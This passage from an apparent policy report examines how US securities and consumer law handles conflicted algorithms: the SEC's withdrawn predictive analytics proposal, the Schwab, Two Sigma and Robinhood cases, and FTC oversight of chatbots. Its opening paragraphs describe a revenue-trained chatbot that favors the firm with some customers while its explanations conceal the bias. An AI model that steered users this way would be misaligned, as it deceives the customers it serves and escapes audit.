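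A firm could probably show reasonable care with a licensed language model if it kept revenue data and promotional instructions out of the prompt, tested the model with randomly labeled products, and repeated the tests whenever the vendor changed the model. It would also help if trained staff reviewed the answers before customers saw them, but they would need to compare many answers because a single biased recommendation can look reasonable.

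The hardest case is a chatbot that talks directly to customers and that a firm has trained on its own sales conversations or rewarded for revenue. The chatbot might favor the firm only with certain customers, its explanations might not mention this bias, and today's audits often miss such behavior. Instructing it to put the customer first might not work, and the only dependable fix would be to retrain it without the suspect data or reward. A firm that wanted to comply would do better not to train its chatbot that way.

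## Whether existing law already reaches conflicted algorithms

Since the SEC withdrew its proposal, regulators have had to rely on older law to address conflicted software. Commissioner Uyeda had called the proposed rule unnecessary because existing duties already covered the conduct, while supporters thought those duties left a gap. Regulators' cases support both views. Regulators could act when a firm misdescribed its software or built an app with conspicuous game-like features, but they rarely challenged what a system was optimizing for.

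### Schwab's cash allocations

In March 2015 Charles Schwab launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser that it advertised as having no advisory fee. Each portfolio held a preset share of its assets in cash, about 6 to 30 percent depending on its risk level. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) explains that Schwab moved this cash to an affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid clients.

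Suppose a client had $100,000 in the service, with $10,000 of it in cash. If the bank lent the cash at 3 percent and paid the client 0.5 percent, it would keep $250 a year. That equals a 0.25 percent advisory fee on the whole portfolio, but the client would never see a charge.

Until November 2018, Schwab said in its disclosures that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash and that the service would seek optimal returns. Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, said the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make."

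In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The total was a $135 million penalty plus about $52 million in profits and interest. The subsidiaries also had to hire an independent consultant to review their policies on the service's disclosures, advertising and marketing.

The SEC charged Schwab with failing to disclose how it was allocating clients' money, and the settlement did not require it to keep less of that money in cash. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) still described a service that earned the company income from clients' cash, but Schwab now told customers that holding the cash lowered their portfolios' performance under certain market conditions.

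An adviser's duty of care still applies after disclosure, so Schwab could not have justified an allocation that plainly served clients badly. But many sensible portfolios include some cash, and the SEC would have had to show that no reasonable adviser would have held so much. ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported that six days before the settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action alleging that the service breached Schwab's fiduciary duty. Neither case established that a disclosed allocation of this kind is unlawful. The 2023 proposal would have offered an easier test by comparing the allocation with the one Schwab would have chosen without the bank's revenue. That would have worked only if the SEC had extended the rule to an affiliate's revenue.

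It is hard to tell how many other robo-advisers had similar conflicts. A footnote in the proposing release, printed in the Federal Register (2023), quotes a 2021 law review article by Duffy and Parrish, who wrote that robo-advisers "can be, and often are, intentionally programmed to favor the institution." Their examples included rebalancing portfolios in ways that earn the firm more fees. The footnote gives no figure for how often this happens.

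A later case better supports the rule's critics. In January 2025 the SEC charged Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager that trades using computer models, with breaching its fiduciary duty. The firm had known for years that staff could alter some of its models without approval, but had not fixed the problem. One employee changed more than a dozen models, which cost some funds and accounts about $165 million and benefited others. Prosecutors later alleged that the employee made the changes to earn higher pay. Two Sigma repaid the losses and agreed to $90 million in penalties. The SEC therefore did not need a rule about AI to punish an adviser for poor control of its models. But the duty it enforced applies to advisers, and Two Sigma already knew its models were vulnerable. The 2023 proposal would also have required firms to look for conflicts they did not yet know about.

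### Massachusetts and Robinhood

States also regulate brokers, and Massachusetts has gone further than the SEC. Its securities regulator, Secretary of the Commonwealth William Galvin, thought Reg BI was too weak and adopted a fiduciary rule for brokers in March 2020. According to the state's highest court in *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth & another* (Wendlandt, 2023), a broker must try to avoid conflicts of interest, eliminate those it cannot reasonably avoid, and mitigate any that remain. It must also give advice "without regard to" the interests of anyone but the customer, and disclosing a conflict does not by itself satisfy the duty.

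The Massachusetts rule is stricter than the SEC's 2023 proposal in one respect. A broker that used its revenue only to break ties between funds might have complied with the proposal, but its advice would not be "without regard to" its own interest, as Massachusetts requires. The rule is also narrower than the proposal because, like Reg BI, it applies only when a broker gives advice or makes a recommendation.

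Galvin brought a case against Robinhood in 2020, alleging among other things that the app encouraged inexperienced customers to trade frequently and take risks. The complaint treated lists such as "100 Most Popular" and "Top Movers" as equivalent to recommendations. Robinhood replied that it offered only self-directed trading and gave no advice. In April 2021 Robinhood sued to overturn the fiduciary rule, and a lower court ruled that Galvin had exceeded his office's authority.

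The state's Supreme Judicial Court reversed that decision on August 25, 2023, a month after the SEC issued its proposal. State law bans "unethical or dishonest" practices in the securities business and lets the secretary define the term. Robinhood argued that the definition had to follow industry norms, which had long held brokers to a lower standard than advisers. Wendlandt answered that brokers had abandoned the old model by giving more advice, marketing themselves as advisers and, in some cases, replacing commissions with payment for order flow.

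The court also rejected Robinhood's argument that Reg BI overrode the state rule. Robinhood relied on the SEC's stated aim of preserving investors' access to different services, but the SEC had qualified that aim with the words "to the extent possible." The SEC had also known that some states held brokers to fiduciary standards, and had declined to say whether Reg BI overrode those laws. The court concluded that Reg BI set a minimum standard that states could exceed. It listed California, Missouri, South Carolina and South Dakota as states that apply a strict fiduciary standard to brokers.

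The court decided only that the rule was valid. It did not decide whether Robinhood's lists and notifications were recommendations, which would have determined whether the rule applied to them. The parties settled in January 2024 before anyone answered that question.

The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024) describes customers with a median age of about 31 and a median account balance of about $240. About half were investing for the first time. It also describes 25 customers with no investment experience who together made 125,790 trades, or about 5,000 each. The order does not report whether they lost money or how much of their trading the app's features caused.

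Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million, a fine that also covered a 2021 data breach affecting about 117,000 people in the state. For Massachusetts customers, it also agreed to:

- stop using confetti or other celebratory images tied to how often a customer trades;
- stop using features that imitate games of chance, such as a digital scratch-off ticket that revealed a free stock;
- stop letting customers move up a waitlist by tapping the screen, which they had been able to do up to 1,000 times a day;
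- remove emojis from messages about a transaction;
- stop sending general notifications that promote particular lists of stocks;
- label lists that it compiled from its own customers' activity.

Robinhood had already removed the confetti and the scratch-off ticket in the spring of 2021 and had stopped sending notifications promoting lists by January 2022, so the order mostly kept old features from returning. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the allegations about its app, and a spokesperson rejected the idea that any part of it was "gamified," according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges* (2024).

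None of the bans mentions a model's objective. A broker could comply with all six terms while training a model to choose the price alert most likely to make each customer trade, as long as the alert contained no confetti or emoji and did not promote a list. An independent consultant also had to review Robinhood's policies on digital engagement practices for inexperienced customers, which could have led to broader changes. But while a regulator could see the banned features on a phone, finding the model's objective would have required access to the broker's systems.

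The Massachusetts Securities Division's order based the violations on a failure to supervise and on an older requirement that brokers observe "high standards of commercial honor." It did not cite the fiduciary rule that Galvin had defended in court. FINRA has a rule with the same wording, and many states have similar ones, so other regulators could bring comparable cases without showing that a prompt was a recommendation. But a settlement does not bind courts elsewhere, and a broker that contested such a case could argue that the general wording gave it no warning that a truthful price alert was improper.

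Robinhood agreed to pay up to $10.2 million in a separate settlement with a group of states. That case concerned operational and technical failures, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Maryland Joins in $10 Million Settlement with Robinhood for Failing Investors* (2024), so it did not test whether the app's design was lawful.

### False claims about AI

The SEC's best-known AI cases concern "AI washing," in which a firm exaggerates its use of AI. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which together paid $400,000 in penalties. Delphia had told the public that it used clients' personal data in a model that predicted which companies would succeed, but the SEC found it had no such capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

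In such cases, the SEC compares a firm's statements with what its technology does. A firm that advertises a model that doesn't exist has misled investors even if it has no conflict of interest. But a firm can use a model that steers clients toward funds that are profitable for the firm without making a false claim about AI, as long as it describes the model accurately.

A false-statement case can cover an algorithm's objective if the firm has said something about it. Schwab told clients that the service would seek optimal returns, and the SEC objected because revenue had determined the cash allocation. But a firm can fix a false statement by changing the system or the statement, and changing the statement is usually cheaper. An adviser that describes its model vaguely may still be liable, because it must disclose its conflicts fully and fairly. A broker has no equivalent duty under Reg BI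 when its prompts fall short of recommendations, and it can avoid AI washing by saying little about how it chooses those prompts.

### Federal oversight in late 2026

The SEC's Division of Examinations, which inspects brokers and advisers, planned to check in fiscal 2026 whether firms' statements about their AI were accurate, according to AltsWire. Its published annual priorities also included automated investment tools, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq.

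The SEC (2026) announced its fiscal 2027 examination priorities on October 23, 2026. It calls AI "super intelligence" in them because a September 29 executive order directed federal agencies to use that term. Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* that the emphasis has moved toward protecting firms from AI-enabled attacks, such as a faked voicemail in which the chief executive orders a payment. InvestmentNews (2026) reports in *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* that examiners have also been asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use AI.

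Conflicts of interest remain an examination priority, but mostly without reference to software. *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will consider whether financial incentives make advisers' advice less impartial, including in how advisers manage clients' cash. This could bring a robo-adviser with Schwab's conflict to their attention. The focus on advisers' conflicts follows a June 2026 alert in which SEC staff described conflicts that advisers had disclosed incompletely or not at all. For brokers, reviews under Reg BI will concentrate on three areas, none of which covers a notification that is not a recommendation: recommendations to move retirement savings or open a type of account, whether brokers consider reasonable alternatives, and whether they weigh costs.

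Examination priorities do not create legal duties. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) opens with a disclaimer that the document has no legal force and does not change the law. Examiners can ask a broker what its notification system maximizes and refer what they find to the enforcement division, but enforcement staff would need to identify a legal duty that the broker broke.

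In August 2025 the SEC set up a task force to expand its own use of AI. The examinations division now plans to use AI tools in its inspections, and Hunter quotes a law firm's view that examiners with such tools "may simply find more." They might, for example, find patterns in trading records that an examiner reading a sample of accounts would miss. Such tools would help the SEC enforce existing duties but would not extend those duties to more kinds of software.

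FINRA reminded brokers in a June 2024 notice that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker must supervise its use of the tools, and its communications with the public must be fair and balanced whether a person or a chatbot writes them. The communications standards mainly concern the content of a message, so "This stock is down 9 percent today" can be fair and accurate even if the broker's system sent it because the customer tends to trade after bad news.

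### Chatbots from companies that are not brokers or advisers

People can also ask a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, whether to sell a stock. The company behind it is usually not registered as a broker or an adviser, so its duties depend on whether it meets the legal definition of either.

An investment adviser is anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. An AI company could argue that its subscribers pay for a general tool and that investment questions are a small part of its business. It could also cite the law's exclusion for publishers, which the Supreme Court applied in 1985 to newsletters that gave all readers the same impersonal advice. That comparison is weak when a chatbot reviews a user's own holdings and suggests what to sell. The argument about the company's business is stronger, but it would weaken if the company advertised the chatbot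 as a financial adviser or charged extra for investment advice.

An AI company owes its users loyalty and care under the Advisers Act if it meets the act's definition of an adviser, but not otherwise. It cannot avoid these duties by failing to register, because the act's ban on fraud, which is the basis of the fiduciary duty, also applies to unregistered advisers. If the company also earned a fee each time a user traded through a linked brokerage account, the SEC might treat it as an unregistered broker, since pay tied to transactions is a common sign of brokerage.

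The 2023 proposal would have left most of this gap open. It would have covered a broker that licensed a language model, but not an AI company that offered the same model directly to the public and was neither a broker nor an adviser.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive and unfair practices, which it can apply to AI companies whether or not they are advisers. If a chatbot presented a sponsored fund as its impartial choice, the FTC could call this deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

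The unfairness test could apply even if the company disclosed the sponsorship. A small loss can count as substantial when many people suffer it. The company would argue that users who saw a "Sponsored" label could easily avoid the loss. The FTC could answer with experiments like the one by Salvi and colleagues, in which a label and a warning barely reduced the share of people who chose the books a chatbot was promoting. But that experiment concerned books, so the FTC would still need evidence that the advice was likely to cost investors money. It would also have to weigh the harm against the value of free or cheap advice to people who would otherwise have none.

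The FTC can order a company to stop a practice, and in some privacy cases it has required companies to delete models built from improperly obtained data. A similar order against a model trained to promote sponsors would remove the conflict itself, which the Schwab settlement did not do. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its main method of recovering consumers' losses.

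### Which designs regulators could act on

The table applies existing law to eight designs. Some entries are predictions, because regulators and courts have not decided every point.

| Conflicted design | Can a regulator act today? | Duty | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser holds extra cash to earn revenue and hides the reason | Yes, as with Schwab | Adviser's duty of loyalty | Penalty, repayment and better disclosure |
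| Robo-adviser does the same but discloses it fully | Only if the allocation is not in the client's best interest | Adviser's duty of care | Possibly a different allocation, but the case is hard to prove |
| Adviser ignores a known weakness that lets staff alter its models | Yes, as with Two Sigma | Adviser's fiduciary duty | Penalty and repayment |
| Broker's software recommends an in-house fund that is clearly worse for the customer | Yes | Reg BI, and state fiduciary rules where they exist | Penalty, repayment and changes to the broker's policies |
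| Broker's app uses confetti and scratch-off tickets to encourage trading | Yes in Massachusetts, and possibly elsewhere | General standards of fair conduct | Fine and a ban on the features |
| Broker's system picks truthful alerts to maximize trades, and none is a recommendation | Doubtful | General standards of fair conduct | Uncertain, since the Massachusetts settlement did not ban such systems |
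| General chatbot secretly favors sponsored investments | Yes | FTC's ban on deception, and an adviser's duties if the company meets the definition | Order to stop or disclose, and possibly to retrain or delete the model |
| General chatbot favors sponsored investments and labels them | Possibly | FTC's ban on unfair practices, and an adviser's duties if the company meets the definition | Order to stop, if the FTC can prove substantial harm that users cannot reasonably avoid |

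## How the proposal was contested, delayed and withdrawn

The SEC never voted on a final version of the rule. NAPA noted that the July 2023 vote to propose the rule split along party lines. Gensler chaired the agency for almost 18 months after that vote, and Democrats held three of the five seats until his last few days. But by May 2024 he was considering a revised proposal, and the 2024 election gave control of the agency to commissioners who had opposed the rule from the start.

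### The comment period and Congress

The public could comment from August 9 to October 10, 2023. Thirteen trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the SEC to withdraw the rule, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Senate bill would block SEC rule to regulate technology in financial services*. LSTA made the same request in two comment letters, partly because it considered the SEC's legal authority "dubious."

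The SEC did not extend the deadline, but it kept adding letters and records of meetings to the public file. The memo *Meeting with Members of the Investment Company Institute* (Hunter-Ceci, 2024) records that Commissioner Uyeda discussed the proposal on March 21, 2024 with the institute, which represents investment funds, and staff from BlackRock, T. Rowe Price and other fund managers. Uyeda had already voted against the proposal, so the meeting shows that the industry had access to him but not that it changed his mind.

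William Birdthistle, who directed the SEC's Division of Investment Management and was one of the proposal's main drafters, told a congressional hearing in September 2023 that the breadth of "covered technology" concerned him too. The comment period was still open, and he invited commenters to suggest alternatives. Mulholland reports this in *SEC Considering Modified Version of Much Maligned Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*.

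On February 6, 2024, Republican Senators Ted Cruz and Bill Hagerty introduced the Protecting Innovation in Investment Act, which would have barred the SEC from finalizing, implementing or enforcing the rule. NAPA reported that the bill also covered any substantially similar rule, so it might have blocked a narrower version too.

The sponsors' press release, *Sens. Cruz and Hagerty Launch Effort to Protect Americans’ Affordable Access* (Senate Commerce Committee), warned that even choosing a color for an app could trigger a manual compliance review. The senators were describing a routine design decision, whereas Gensler's color example involved software that learns each customer's preference. The proposal clearly covered Gensler's case, but it was less clear whether it covered a designer who picks one color for everyone, because the SEC also wanted to cover design features that "nudge" investors.

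The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee the same day, the last action that LegiScan's *Protecting Innovation in Investment Act* (2024) records. Democrats controlled the Senate, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Two Democrats, Representatives Sherman and Foster, were also concerned and asked the SEC to clarify the proposal.

### The planned revision

The proposal remained unpopular with the firms it would have covered. Karen Barr, president of the Investment Adviser Association, told Gensler at the group's March 2024 conference that the proposal caused the "highest level of anxiety" among members, according to PLANADVISER's *Gensler Defends Predictive Analytics to Skeptical Audience*. Birdthistle said at an association conference that month that the definition of covered technology would probably have to change, but that he did not expect the project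 to go away.

Gensler first spoke publicly about a revision on May 16, 2024, in *Jack Bogle, Haystacks, and Putting the Interest of the Clients First*, a speech on asset management. He said he had asked staff to consider seeking further comment, "possibly, on a modified proposal" (Gensler, 2024). A week later he told an Investment Company Institute meeting that the substance of the letters had persuaded him, rather than their number or who had written them. He said he could not predict whether the SEC would issue a new proposal, since he had only one of five votes, but he still defended the rule's purpose.

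Federal agencies publish an agenda of planned rules with target dates twice a year. The SEC's fall 2023 agenda listed the rule at the final stage. The spring 2024 agenda, released that July, moved it back to the proposal stage, according to the law firm Vedder Price. The new target was October 2024 (Seward & Kissel, 2024). Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces Spring 2024 Regulatory Agenda* (2024) pointed out that the target did not bind the SEC, because the agenda reflected only the chair's priorities.

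Even if the SEC had met the target, it would have had almost no time to adopt the rule before a new president took office. In 2023, 76 days passed between the vote to propose the rule and the end of the comment period. If the SEC had issued a new proposal on October 31, 2024 and followed the same schedule, comments would have closed on January 15, 2025, leaving staff five days before the inauguration to analyze them and write a final rule.

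According to Seward & Kissel, most administrations try to finish significant rules at least six months before a possible handover. One reason is the Congressional Review Act, which lets a new Congress overturn rules that agencies adopted late in the previous one. Doing so takes only simple majorities and the president's signature. By the time Gensler's revised schedule came out, the rule's adoption effectively depended on Democrats keeping the White House.

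The SEC had still not released the new proposal when Goodwin's *SEC Rulemaking Returns After Quiet Stretch* (2024) reviewed the agenda that October, and the agency never published a draft.

### The SEC's legal authority

An agency can make only the rules that Congress authorizes. The SEC relied mainly on section 211(h)(2) of the Advisers Act and the identically worded section 15(l)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs brokers. Congress added both provisions through section 913 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. They direct the SEC to restrict, where appropriate, conflicts of interest that it considers "contrary to the public interest and the protection of investors."

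The main legal dispute was over who counts as an investor. Most of section 913 concerns "retail customers," defined as natural persons who receive personalized investment advice and use it mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The SEC could use these provisions to protect pension plans, insurance companies and hedge fund investors only if "investors" had its ordinary meaning rather than meaning retail customers.

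The SEC had already relied on section 211(h) for separate rules for private fund advisers, which it adopted on August 23, 2023, four weeks after it proposed the predictive analytics rule. The adviser rules restricted certain fees and preferential terms for some investors, and required audits and quarterly statements. Six industry groups, including LSTA and the Managed Funds Association, sued on September 1. Both groups also opposed the predictive analytics proposal.

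### The Fifth Circuit's decision

On June 5, 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the private fund rules in full in *NA of Private Fund Managers v. SEC* (2024). Judge Engelhardt, writing for a three-judge panel, accepted that section 211(h) seemed "at first blush" to cover all investors, but concluded that its context supported a narrower meaning.

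Their reasoning began with how Congress had treated private funds. Since 1940, Congress had exempted these funds from most of the rules that govern mutual funds, on the theory that sophisticated investors can negotiate their own terms. When it increased oversight of private fund advisers in 2010, it did so in a part of Dodd-Frank more than 250 pages away from section 913, which refers to retail customers at least 30 times. Section 913 also forbids the SEC, when setting a standard of conduct, to define "customer" to include investors in a private fund.

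The SEC argued that Congress had deliberately written "retail customer" in the earlier subsections and "investors" in this one. Courts usually presume that different terms in the same law have different meanings. But the judges thought it unlikely that Congress would extend the law to a new group in the middle of a provision otherwise about retail investing. They also gave some weight to the heading, "Other matters," reasoning that the other matters should resemble what came before. Better Markets had dismissed the heading when it defended the predictive analytics proposal.

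Another court could reasonably have reached the opposite result, since the wording of the subsection favored the SEC while the rest of section 913 favored the industry.

The judges also rejected the SEC's reliance on its other main source of authority, section 206(4) of the Advisers Act, which allows rules to prevent fraud. They held that the SEC must first define the fraudulent practice and then explain how the rule would prevent it. That requirement would have been difficult for the predictive analytics rule to meet, because the rule defined conflicts to include many uses of software that were neither deceptive nor harmful.

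### Which parts of the proposal were at risk

The decision did not directly affect the predictive analytics proposal and was binding only on courts in three states. But the Advisers Act lets a challenger sue in the circuit where it has its main office. The Fifth Circuit accepted the private fund case because one of the six groups was based in Texas. Opponents of the predictive analytics rule could probably have sued there in the same way.

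Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Power to Regulate Hedge Funds Dealt Blow by Appeals Court* noted that the SEC was relying on the same part of Dodd-Frank for the predictive analytics proposal. The law firm Freshfields thought the proposal was open to challenge where it protected investors other than retail customers. The table applies the court's interpretation to each group the proposal would have protected. It assumes that a court would read the identical provision for brokers the same way, which the Fifth Circuit did not decide.

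| Group the proposal would have protected | Would the SEC still have had authority? |
|---|---|
| Investors in hedge funds and other private funds | No, at least under section 211(h) |
| Advisers' institutional clients, such as pension plans | Probably not, since a retail customer is a natural person |
| Individuals who own mutual funds | Uncertain, because the fund's adviser usually gives them no personalized advice |
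| Individuals who are clients of an adviser | Yes |
| Individuals who receive a broker's recommendations | Yes |
| Individuals who receive a broker's prompts but no recommendations | Uncertain, because they may not receive personalized advice |

The requirements for written policies and records would probably have survived only for the groups that the SEC could still protect. In the private fund case, the court struck down a record-keeping requirement because the rules it supported were invalid.

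Based on figures in the SEC's proposal, an adviser rule limited to individual clients would have covered about 96 percent of advisers' clients but only about 15 percent of the money they managed. Most of the concern about apps and robo-advisers involved individual clients, so the SEC could have narrowed the rule this way and still served much of its purpose.

The last row of the table was a more serious problem, because those prompts were the gap in Reg BI that the SEC wanted to close. A customer who picks their own trades and receives only such prompts might not be getting "personalized investment advice," and so might not be a retail customer. If the SEC had argued that an alert selected for one customer is personalized advice, it would have come close to calling the alert a recommendation, which Reg BI already covered. A better argument was that the Fifth Circuit had included "prospective"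 retail customers, since a broker might later advise someone who now uses only its app. No court has decided whether that would have been enough.

### What Loper Bright changed

On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision under which judges had generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. Under the new ruling, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges must decide for themselves what a law means, although they may still consider the agency's view.

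*Loper Bright* made it harder for the SEC to win the same argument in other appeals courts, though it did not change the outcome in the Fifth Circuit, which had interpreted section 211(h) for itself 23 days earlier. Under *Chevron*, the SEC could have argued in another circuit that "investors" was ambiguous and that its broad interpretation was reasonable. After *Loper Bright*, it would have had to persuade the judges that its interpretation was the best one.

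The SEC would have kept more freedom to decide which conflicts to restrict. The Supreme Court recognized that Congress can give an agency discretion, within limits that courts enforce. Section 211(h)(2) gives the SEC such discretion by referring to conflicts that it "deems" contrary to the public interest. A court might therefore have let the SEC decide that disclosure was not enough for software with conflicts of interest, even if it did not let the SEC decide who counted as an investor.

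### The change of administration

Donald Trump won the presidential election on November 5, 2024. That December, the outgoing and incoming chairs of the House Financial Services Committee sent letters to the agencies it oversees, warning against rulemaking late in President Biden's term and telling them to preserve their documents. The committee announced the letters in *McHenry, Hill Warn Biden Administration Against Partisan, Eleventh-Hour Rulemakings* (2024).

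Lizárraga left the SEC on January 17, 2025, and Gensler on January 20. Of the three remaining commissioners, Peirce and Uyeda had voted against the proposal and only Crenshaw had voted for it. Trump made Uyeda acting chair. On his first day in office, Trump ordered a freeze on new federal regulations, which Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop SEC Erases Ambitious Gensler-Era Rulemaking Agenda* describes as a likely origin of the later withdrawals. In February he ordered independent agencies, including the SEC, to submit draft regulations for review.

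On March 11, the Managed Funds Association asked the SEC to withdraw every proposal still pending from Gensler's term, according to the Better Markets fact sheet *Chair Atkins' Agenda is the Industry's Agenda* (Schiffrin, 2025). On March 31, all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC to withdraw 14 rules. Predictive data analytics was seventh on their list, according to Finadium's *US House Financial Services letter to the SEC on 14 rules*. The SEC also withdrew 14 proposals that June, but the lists differed because the committee's included rules the SEC had already adopted, such as one on disclosing executive pay.

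Between those two letters, on March 27, the SEC held a public roundtable on AI. Uyeda said the agency should generally avoid "overly prescriptive" AI rules that could soon become outdated, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Peirce (2025) also asked how the SEC could keep AI rules from becoming outdated. The SEC had cited the same concern to justify its broad definition of covered technology, which both commissioners had criticized. A definition narrow enough to exclude spreadsheets might have needed updating sooner.

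Crenshaw (2025), one of the commissioners who had voted for the proposal, discussed it twenty months later in *Remarks at the SEC Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Industry*. She said she had read the entire comment file and that many people had found the proposal's scope inappropriate, but she did not say whether she agreed. She said that when she asked financial firms how they defined and used AI, "no one is on the same page." She wanted the roundtable to start with basic questions, including what AI is, which she thought the SEC still needed to settle.

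Paul Atkins, Trump's nominee for chair, had his Senate confirmation hearing on the day of the roundtable. He told senators that regulation should be "smart, effective, and appropriately tailored" and stay within the regulator's legal authority. The Senate confirmed him in April.

### The withdrawal notice

On June 12, 2025, the SEC announced that it was withdrawing 14 proposals, effective June 17. It said that it "does not intend to issue final rules with respect to these proposals" and that it would issue a new proposal if it decided to regulate any of these areas.

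The SEC was not required to withdraw the proposals formally and could have left them pending, as the law firm K&L Gates noted in Mondaq's *The Great SEC Spring Clean Up*. Because the SEC withdrew them, a later commission that wanted to revive the 2023 rule would have to publish a new proposal and take public comment again, as Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* points out.

The notice contained the same short explanation for all 14 proposals and no reason specific to predictive data analytics. Dechert's *A Deep Dive Into 14 Nixed Gensler-Era SEC Rule Proposals* confirms that the SEC gave no formal rationale for withdrawing any of them. The notice therefore did not settle whether disclosure was enough, whether firms could test their software, or whether existing law already covered the conduct.

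Elsewhere, the SEC gave only general reasons. *Trump SEC chair scraps proposed market rules as he charts new path*, by Palma, Clarfelt and Platt, reports that the agency told the Financial Times it was returning to its roots of "promoting, rather than stifling, innovation." That September, Atkins (2025) said in *SEC Chair Atkins Speaks on Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda* that the withdrawn items did not fit the goal of regulation "appropriately tailored within the confines of our statutory authority," but he did not say which of them exceeded that authority.

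The other withdrawn proposals included rules on cybersecurity, the safekeeping of clients' assets, and environmental and social disclosures by funds. One dated from October 2020, before Gensler joined the SEC. The agency also withdrew its 2022 proposal on best execution, which it had cited when it left order routing out of the predictive analytics rule. The June 2025 withdrawals therefore removed the proposed rules for brokers on both prompting customers to trade and routing the resulting orders.

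### Reactions

Benjamin Schiffrin, director of securities policy at Better Markets, told the Financial Times that the withdrawals were "potentially very harmful to investors" and had ended the SEC's first real attempt to regulate AI in the securities industry. In the August fact sheet, he criticized the SEC for not explaining how the proposed rules would have stifled innovation, or why investors did not need protection from biased AI. He concluded that Atkins was following the industry's agenda.

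Industry groups welcomed the decision. Paul Cellupica, general counsel of the Investment Company Institute, said they had told the SEC explicitly that the proposals were "not well thought through." The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for less regulation, singled out the predictive analytics rule in *Good News about Rule Reform at the SEC* as an excellent example of a rule to drop.

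Lance Dial, a partner at K&L Gates, said "good riddance" to most of the 14 proposals, but added that the SEC had not necessarily abandoned their goals and could pursue them in other ways. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, called the withdrawal "unusual" and thought it was meant as a rejection of Gensler's whole approach. According to Palma and colleagues, some experts were surprised that Atkins had also withdrawn less politically charged proposals, such as the one on cybersecurity. This suggests that the SEC did not choose which proposals to withdraw mainly by how controversial they were.

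### Why the SEC never adopted the rule

Drafting problems, industry opposition, legal risk and the election could each help explain the outcome. The dates show that they mattered at different stages.

Drafting problems best explain the delay in 2024. While the comment period was still open, Birdthistle admitted that the definition was too broad, and Gensler later said that the substance of the comment letters had led him to consider changes. Gensler had a reason to say this, since it sounds better than giving in to pressure, but Birdthistle's earlier admission makes it more credible. Drafting problems do not explain the withdrawal, because the SEC could have fixed them in a new proposal, as Gensler planned to do.

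The effect of industry opposition is hard to separate from the effect of the proposal's drafting flaws, because the industry wrote many of the letters that pointed them out. In 2025 the SEC did almost exactly what the Managed Funds Association had asked for three months earlier, which Schiffrin treats as a sign of the industry's influence. However, Peirce and Uyeda had published their objections on the day of the original vote, before the comment period began. The SEC's new leaders may already have agreed with the industry, and the public record cannot show how much the lobbying contributed to the withdrawal.

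Gensler announced his rethink 20 days before the Fifth Circuit ruled, so the decision cannot have caused it. SEC lawyers knew of the risk because the private fund lawsuit had been pending since September 2023, but Gensler did not mention it as a reason. The project also continued after the decision. A month later, Gensler issued a statement on the SEC's agenda, which still included a second proposal, according to Orrick's *SEC to issue second rounds of NPRM for RIA custody rule* (2024). The decision might have led the SEC to limit the new version to retail investors, but the SEC did not publish a draft, so there is no way to tell.

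The election best explains the withdrawal. It left the proposal's opponents in the majority, and they withdrew it along with 13 other proposals on largely unrelated subjects. Proskauer observed that most people already doubted the new commission would adopt any of them. But the election does not explain why the SEC had not adopted the rule in the 15 months before the vote.

The SEC had also started late, proposing the rule in July 2023, more than two years after Gensler became chair in April 2021. The private fund rules took about 18 months from proposal to adoption. At that pace, even without a second proposal, the SEC would have adopted the predictive analytics rule in early February 2025, about two weeks after Gensler left. To adopt it before he left, the SEC would have had to write a simpler rule or start earlier.

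It is also uncertain what would have happened to the proposal if Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Plans to Issue 4 Proposals by End of 2024* noted that she might not have kept Gensler as chair, and no public record shows whether three commissioners would have voted for a revised rule.

The rule might not have survived even if the SEC had adopted it before the election. The SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, and the Chamber of Commerce challenged it in court. After the change of administration, but before Atkins became chair, the SEC told the court it would no longer defend the climate rule. The new leadership could have done the same with a rule on predictive data analytics, especially since an appeals court had already interpreted its legal basis narrowly.

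## Other laws that restrict what a system may optimize for

The SEC never applied its rule, so evidence on whether regulators can enforce a similar one has to come from other laws. US regulators once banned airline reservation systems from using a particular factor to rank flights. The European Union and New York State have restricted the personal data that social media platforms use to choose posts. The UK and the Netherlands have banned payments that gave investment advisers a reason to favor some products over others.

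### Airline reservation displays

In 1976, American Airlines and United Airlines began installing terminals for their reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, in travel agencies. An agent who entered a route and a departure time saw a ranked list of flights on many airlines. By common estimates, agents made most of their bookings from the first screen of results and about half from the first line.

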